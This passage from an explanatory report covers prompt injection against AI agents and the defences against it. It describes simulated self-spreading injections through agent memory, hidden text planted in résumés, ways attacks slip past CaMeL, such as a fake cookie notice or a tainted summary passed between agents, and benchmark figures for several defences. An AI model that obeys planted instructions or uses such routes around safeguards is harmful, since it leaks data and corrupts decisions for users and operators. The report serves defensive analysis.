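| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 93% | 76% |

The first infection was easy on every model, and the models differed mainly in how long the chain continued. With GPT-5.6 Luna, about 71 per cent of chains survived each further link, so about half of the remaining chains died out every two links. Many of the DeepSeek chains stopped only because the simulation ended.

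In three larger simulations with 30 assistants and three planted files at the start, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 to 100 per cent of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. The paper's conclusion attributes this reach of 60 to 100 per cent to a single planted file, but with one file the average reach ranged from 38 to 98 per cent, as in the table.

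In the larger simulations, each assistant infected early passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. According to *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread through conversations between agents, an infection tends to grow when an agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that each contact passes it on. In one of the paper's examples, p was about 16 per cent at the third step, a rate at which seven contacts per agent would be enough for growth.

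An attack that spreads between assistants increases total exposure even if it eventually dies out. If each success causes R further successes on average, and R stays below 1, the final number is 1/(1 − R) times the original. Ten successes become 20 if R is 0.5 and 100 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the number grows until few uninfected assistants are left, as happened in the simulations.

A few widely read files can cause many of the infections. In one DeepSeek simulation, a single file infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps. It accounted for 22 of the 30 infections, apparently including those that the 14 assistants passed on. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended the outbreak while such files remained in use, because the next one the assistant read could infect it again.

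These results show what could happen in a poorly protected system. The assistants ran on OpenClaw, which by default does not screen what they save to memory and lets them contact public websites. A company that blocked unknown outside addresses would cut off the attacker's server. The attacks also took work to develop. The researchers ran 4,002 development jobs before a version spread on GPT-5.6 Luna, and they gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They warn that this failure is not evidence that Grok is immune, since attacks on Luna were doing about as badly at that stage.

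There is little evidence of such spread outside simulations so far. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, but affected only simulated tools.

### Many products share a few models

Seemingly unrelated tools, such as a résumé screener, a mail assistant and a shopping agent, may run on the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attacker. In their setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates, with errors independent of the other firm's, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

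If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the second name on the shared list. If it ranked the candidates itself, it would get its first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person. An independent second ranking can improve the firms' combined hires more than a small gain in accuracy does. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though their combined hires would be better if both kept their recruiters.

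The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better, on average, when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

Later work disputes how much this matters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that every employer will exclude the same person.

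When employers share a model, planted text that works on one of them can work on all of them. Suppose ten employers use unrelated models, and 5 per cent of planted texts work on each model. An applicant's text has about a 40 per cent chance of working on at least one employer and almost no chance of working on all ten. If the employers share one model that always responds the same way, the text has a 5 per cent chance of working on all ten and a 95 per cent chance of working on none. The expected number of successes is 0.5 in both cases, so the formula alone does not show the difference.

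The difference appears when the applicant can practise, because someone who buys access to the shared model and finds a text that works can send it to all ten employers. The 5 per cent failure rate, which assumes a text chosen blindly, then no longer applies. Real models are less uniform than in this example, because their answers vary from one run to the next and each product adds its own instructions. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, although at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models.

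The same planted text can also hijack several different models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how many of the tasks in which planted text hijacked one model also led to a hijack on another. The average was 82.5 per cent for attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 and 39.1 per cent for those that succeeded against the less robust DeepSeek-R1. Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern with attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

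Part of this pattern comes from the weaker models, which are vulnerable to many attacks regardless of which model the attacks were developed on. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier public competition, found that most attacks were closely tailored to one model and one harmful action, though a significant minority worked on others with minimal changes. An attacker needs only one of that minority. Using a different model from one's competitors therefore gives some protection, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent, like those of Kleinberg and Raghavan's recruiters.

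### Writers change what they write

The share of documents with planted text also depends on delegation, because people have more reason to write for a model once they know it makes the decisions. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the number would stop being a useful predictor.

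Hardt and colleagues model this as a game. A designer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people, and each person can then change the information the rule uses, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2. If a rejected person can gain acceptance for a cost of less than 2, they make the lowest-cost change that achieves it. The designer wants the rule to classify people correctly according to what they were like before the change.

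The designer can do well if useful signals are hard to fake. If people can change their inputs without effort or risk, everyone the rule would reject switches to something it accepts. The rule then accepts everyone, or no one if it rejects every possible input, and no longer separates good candidates from bad ones. Text is close to this extreme, since adding a hidden list of skills to a résumé takes a few minutes. The main deterrent is the risk of getting caught, which falls when an employer removes the person who checks.

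In the worked example, suppose applicants learn that nobody reviews the model's scores, and the share who plant text rises from 1 to 2 per cent. Removing the reviewer then raises the number of bad outcomes from 10 to 100, even if the number of applications stays at its original level.

Keeping the model's role or its criteria secret would slow this down, but Hardt and colleagues do not consider secrecy a robust solution. Information leaks, and outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces. The graduate who compared her interview rates with and without hidden prompts did a crude version of this.

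Real applicants have not adapted as steadily as the theory suggests. The share of résumés with hidden text in hireEZ's data rose in 2024 and then fell back, even though employers were still adopting AI. Fear of detection may explain the fall, as the researchers suspect. That would fit the theory, because a higher risk of punishment makes cheating less worthwhile. Applicants also rarely know which AI model will read their résumé or how it works, whereas the contestants in the game know the rule exactly.

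### When does total exposure fall?

Exposure falls when improvements in some factors outweigh growth in the others. In the worked example, the attack success rate would have to fall tenfold to offset the lost reviewer and the doubled volume. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell about threefold, while that of OpenAI's own automated attacks fell about eighteenfold. A threefold improvement would leave about 33 of the 100 bad outcomes and an eighteenfold improvement about six, compared with the original ten. Whether such an upgrade offsets the extra delegation depends on which test is closer to the attacks a company will face.

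Automated attackers such as GPT-Red may keep the improvement going. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the tool is meant to find weaknesses so that the company can fix them before wide release. Attackers can build similar tools, and their attacks can spread across products that share a model, but the developer can also fix a weakness for all of those products.

Companies can also close entry points. An agent with six sources and five actions has 30 source-action pairs, and removing one source eliminates five of them. Cline did this when it withdrew the workflow in which Claude read strangers' bug reports. Removing a source reduces exposure only if the work stops or moves somewhere safer. If employees start pasting the same reports into a chatbot, the entry point has moved to a place that is harder to monitor.

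The comparison should also include the harm that occurred before the model was used, because people fall for false claims too. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, like phishing emails. In a separate post on designing agents, OpenAI gives the example of a support worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so it limits what the worker can give away.

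By this standard, the harm that delegation adds is the difference between what the model lets through and what the person would have. It varies with the kind of planted text. White text on a white page could not influence a recruiter who read only the printed résumé, so every success against a model is new harm. An invented qualification might have fooled the recruiter as well, and a model that checked it against a public register could do better. But a liar had to persuade each recruiter separately, while text that works on a shared model can be reused thousands of times with almost no effort.

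Handing a check over to a model can reduce exposure when the people doing it were careless. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that most of its testers approved. At that rate, the 50 errors in the worked example would lead to between five and six bad outcomes, compared with about 43 under the human check. A company could then double its volume and still have only 11. This calculation assumes that planted text is as easy to recognise as the openly dangerous commands in the test. The advantage could be much smaller against a disguised attack like Rehberger's, which got past the same automatic check.

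## What reduces the exposure if models cannot be made immune?

The formula above multiplies several factors to give expected harm, so reducing any one of them reduces the total. Better models are less likely to follow planted instructions, but adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken defences that looked perfect in earlier tests. Operators can control the other factors, which are how much planted text reaches the model, what a misled model can do, and whether anyone catches the result.

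### Fewer and cleaner inputs

Hidden text is the easiest planted text to remove. An employer can compare the displayed page with the extracted text, as the résumé detectors do, or give the model only an image of the page. Neither method protects against lies written in visible text.

Classifiers analyse the content of text, so they can also catch visible attacks. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested a filter from the DRIFT defence that deletes suspicious passages before an agent reads them. On GLM-5, it removed the whole planted passage in 58 per cent of runs and part of it in another 12 per cent. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 53 and 9 per cent. The filter also deleted legitimate material in 4 to 5 per cent of runs, though the agent nearly always recovered it later.

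If only one document in 100 contained planted text, false alarms would outnumber correct ones, as with the detectors tested on sellers' pages. False alarms matter less here because an agent that can fetch the material again loses little.

### Less privilege

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for systems that still receive planted text. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

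- It processes untrusted content.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property also covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval.

Meta uses the example of an email assistant to show how restrictions make a system less useful. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which blocks most attackers but also most strangers with a genuine reason to write. It could run without access to real data, which is useful mainly for testing. Or it could send mail on its own only to trusted recipients, with a person checking drafts to anyone else. Meta's example of a travel assistant keeps web access and the user's private information, but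 asks before every booking and never opens a web address that it composed itself. Attacks such as EchoLeak depended on addresses composed by the model.

An agent's privileges may also change during a session. For example, it may browse the web first and then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the order matters. It compares an agent with an identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text, and counts as a leak only what the first reveals and the second would not. Planted text cannot cause such a leak if the software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. If the software withdraws them later, the model could act on the planted text in the meantime.

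The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model's timing does not depend on the secret data. It also covers only leaks, so an agent that deletes files on command could still satisfy the definition. The definition does not measure usefulness either, so software that blocked every call would satisfy it. An assistant that loses its sending tool when it opens an email cannot reply to that email.

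### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent use its tools after reading untrusted text, but fixes the list of possible actions before the agent reads it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agent finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting.

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the chat. It writes a short program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
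2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. For the extraction step, a second model reads the chat. This quarantined model has no tools and must return an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label recording where it came from and who may see it. The planning model never reads it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies and allows or refuses the call.

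A command in the chat to delete files does nothing, because the program has no step that deletes files. Planted text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Only the policy check in the last step can stop that, and a policy against sending to any address found in the chat would also block the user's request.

CaMeL's effect on task completion depends heavily on the test. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo test suite with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found larger losses on professional tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran it without security policies,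 so these losses came from having to plan before seeing the data.

Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a screen, because it has to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and pages that load differently. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that such plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. Their system kept at most 57 per cent of frontier models' performance. An attacker could also steer the agent into a branch that was already planned. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to the attacker's site without adding a step to the plan.

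CaMeL's protection also fails when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted a command in a database of job applicants and asked three agents, each running CaMeL correctly, to send a coworker a summary of the applicants. The coordinating agent never obeyed the command, but it copied the tainted summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the data to an outside address.

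CaMeL's successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps any value returned by a tool out of the instructions. On its developers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9 per cent without CaMeL to 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and to zero with multi-CaMeL. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that suite without CaMeL, so the suite is a weak test for the best models. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points.

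Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole program before any tool runs. For example, if a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer, the checker can find a path through the plan that skips the approval and send the plan back to the planning model for repair. The checker cannot check values that are known only at run time, and it may also reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

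### Layers in a finished product

Products generally combine several weaker measures. Gavish describes how Google does this for Gemini in Workspace, its office suite. Deterministic rules sanitize web addresses, require user confirmation and restrict which tools can run after one another. Google can change these rules quickly when somebody discovers an attack. Classifiers and prompted models look for planted instructions, and training makes Gemini itself more likely to ignore them. Google reproduces each new attack, generates variants of it and uses them to retrain the classifiers.

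The layers help most if they fail for different reasons. A classifier and a model trained on the same variants may both miss a new style of attack, but a rule about web addresses doesn't depend on how the attack is worded. Google tests its products with each defence on and off, which is the right comparison. However, Gavish gives none of the resulting rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each layer contributes.

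*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does report how often attacks are stopped with and without a similar kind of rule. The software derives a list of permitted commands, files and web destinations from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, asks the user to confirm it, and checks every tool call against it. Averaged over five models, the share of attacks stopped rose from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent for malicious skill files and from 62.1 to 89.5 per cent in one test of poisoned tool descriptions. For planted text in web pages and local files, the models already stopped at least 92.8 per cent of attacks, and the rules raised this to 100 per cent. An attack that needs only permitted files and destinations can still get through.

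### What a person's approval can add

The Rule of Two, Google's layers and ClawGuard all rely on a person at some point, usually to approve the riskiest actions. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so human approval is a weak last defence. Meta also says its Rule of Two can fail if users blindly confirm a warning.

Asking for approval can fail even when the user is attentive. Dongol describes an assistant that asks its user to approve a reply, after which the software permits one use of the sending tool. Planted text can make the model use that permission to send private data before the approved reply goes out. The reply then fails because the permission has already been used. Requiring the user to approve the exact recipient and message prevents this, although someone who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the reply.

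Fewer and more informative approval requests might also help, since Claude Code users seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. With CaMeL, however, the plan contains nothing from untrusted content, so it is more useful for a person to check the values that untrusted text supplied, such as the account number on an invoice. The software should show where each value came from, because a hijacked model might describe it misleadingly.

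### Can separation protect a verdict?

Suppose a CaMeL agent screens job applications. The program opens each résumé, asks the quarantined model for a score and records it. A command planted in a résumé to email the file to a stranger fails, but a command to award full marks succeeds if the quarantined model obeys it. An invented degree also succeeds if the model accepts it as true. The program runs exactly as planned in both of these successful attacks. The operator could forbid anything in the résumé from affecting the score, but the score would then be useless for judging the applicant.

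The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, published in November 2026, tests how far this argument holds. Its 90 cases are set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. The attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, and tries to corrupt the task in progress instead of starting a new one. In each case, the user's request specifies which source is authoritative. For example, the platform's order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence intended to obtain $1,074.99. Zhang and colleagues kept the task and the harmful result fixed and varied what the planted text misrepresented.

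| Target | What the buyer's text does in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Goal | Asks for the higher refund |
| Rule | Claims that policy adds repair costs |
| Consequences | Warns that a lower refund will lead to a chargeback |
| Options | Claims that the system cannot process a lower refund |
| Meaning | Says the recorded amount leaves out a repair allowance |
| Facts | States that the authorised total is the higher amount |

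Five models were tested against 1,343 attacks of these kinds, with no defence and with each of seven defences. Spotlighting marks text from outside, and Sandwich repeats the user's request after each tool result. Full DRIFT combines the filter described above with a check of calls against a planned list. Progent checks calls against a policy that a model writes. ARGUS allows a change only if it is supported by the user's request or by evidence that ARGUS classifies as normal. The table gives the average attack success rate for each target, and its last column gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. All figures are percentages.

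| Defence | Goal | Rule | Consequences | Options | Meaning | Facts | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 21.2 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Spotlighting | 12.7 | 19.0 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 | 98.7 |
| Sandwich | 6.3 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 98.5 |
| DRIFT, filter only | 2.4 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 98.0 |
| DRIFT, full | 2.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 88.9 |
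| Progent | 12.4 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 74.9 |
| ARGUS | 8.1 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 12.3 | 78.9 |
| CaMeL | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 13.3 |

DRIFT's filter works well against text that asks for a different result, but leaves many false facts and false readings of a record in place. This gap is well outside the statistical uncertainty. With no defence, the differences between these kinds of text are less certain, and only false rules clearly succeed more often than plain requests. Checks on tool calls did little because the task requires a refund and only the amount is wrong. On the two models the researchers examined closely, full DRIFT and Progent blocked at most 10 per cent of agents' harmful calls.

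Separation can protect any part of a decision that a trusted record settles, which explains an apparent exception to the argument about verdicts. CaMeL held every form of influence below 2 per cent because the researchers wrote policies that accept values such as a refund amount only from trusted fields. However, it completed only 13.3 per cent of ordinary tasks overall and 5.8 per cent in the marketplace, where most cases are disputes that the agent has to judge. Some of its low attack rate must come from agents that never got far enough to do harm.

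Trusted database fields cannot settle every decision. In one marketplace case, a buyer had measured a used camera's performance and reported faults, and the agent had to decide whether the measurements justified a refund. No database field held the answer, so the agent had to weigh what the two parties had written. A planted instruction to deny the refund fooled none of the five undefended models, but a false report that the manufacturer's service centre had tested the camera and found no defect led three of them to deny it.

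Résumés are harder still, because applicants are the people employers ask about past jobs. Zhang and colleagues count planted text as an attack only if it is meant to settle a question its source has no authority over. They class a false answer from the proper source as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect, so an invented job falls outside their benchmark. CaMeL can stop a hijacked screener from leaking its files, but it cannot verify that the applicant deserves the score.

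### What remains for verdicts

An operator can narrow the question put to the model. The quarantined model might return an applicant's qualifications and years of experience in fixed fields instead of an overall score, which ordinary code would then calculate by published criteria. The model would have no field in which to obey a command to rank the applicant highly. The benchmark offers some indirect support, since plain requests for the attacker's result succeeded in 9.4 per cent of runs when the harm lay in a specific value or choice, compared with 22.9 per cent when it lay in free text. False facts showed no such reduction, and structured fields may even make them more effective, as with invented skills in résumé screeners that read field by field.

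Important fields therefore need evidence that the writer does not control, such as a university's confirmation of a degree or an order record showing a price. Such checks cost money, but an employer needs them only for applicants who are about to advance. Telling the model which source takes precedence when sources conflict also helps. When Zhang and colleagues put this ranking into the standing instructions for each environment, average attack success fell from 17.0 to 8.9 per cent and agents completed 99.3 per cent of ordinary tasks. They warn that the result may be too favourable, because they used the same principles to write the instructions and to build the cases.

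People can check a sample of the verdicts, but how they choose it affects their chance of finding a bad outcome. In the earlier worked example, there were 50 bad outcomes among 100,000 applications once the reviewer was removed. A random sample of 1,000 applications would have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 5,000 applicants reached the interview stage, including all 50, a random sample of 300 from that group would have about a 95 per cent chance. The reviewer should see the extracted text as well as the page, and form a view before seeing the model's score.

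Appeals work only if the person who lost knows what happened. In a refund dispute, the other party can challenge a false claim, which is one reason a Connecticut judge objected to text that only a machine could read. A rejected applicant can ask for a human review but has no way of knowing that another applicant used hidden text to get the interview, and the applicant who benefited will not appeal.

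### What official bodies ask for, and who bears the loss

Official guidance mostly assumes that some attacks will work. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises using safeguards outside the model to limit what it can do if misled, and considering whether a language model suits the job if the remaining risk is intolerable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, likewise suggests that designers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input. It also suggests using several models with different permissions, which is close to CaMeL's approach.

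The EU's AI Act will make robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems once those provisions take effect. High-risk uses include recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, so the Act covers many of the decisions that planted text could corrupt. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures where appropriate against inputs designed to make a model err. That description clearly covers a hidden command, but it covers a padded skills list less clearly, because a model that accepts the list as true is doing what its operator built it to do. The Act also requires human oversight and expects the people responsible to be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, though the evidence about approvals suggests that awareness alone may not change much.

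These rules barely cover who pays when an agent is deceived. The attacker should pay, and courts have punished people who planted text in filings, but a scammer on the web may be impossible to find. The loss then falls on the user, the operator or the model's developer, depending on their contracts and local law. A business cannot count on avoiding liability by blaming its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice its website chatbot had given a passenger, although nobody had attacked the chatbot.

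It is also hard to prove that an agent was hijacked, because it pays with its owner's real credentials and the bank's record looks like an ordinary purchase. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions its owner authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. A record of the user's request, the text the agent read and the exact action that anyone approved would help to settle a dispute. When a model's verdict on an application is corrupted, the loss may fall on a rival applicant who has no contract with the operator and no access to that record.
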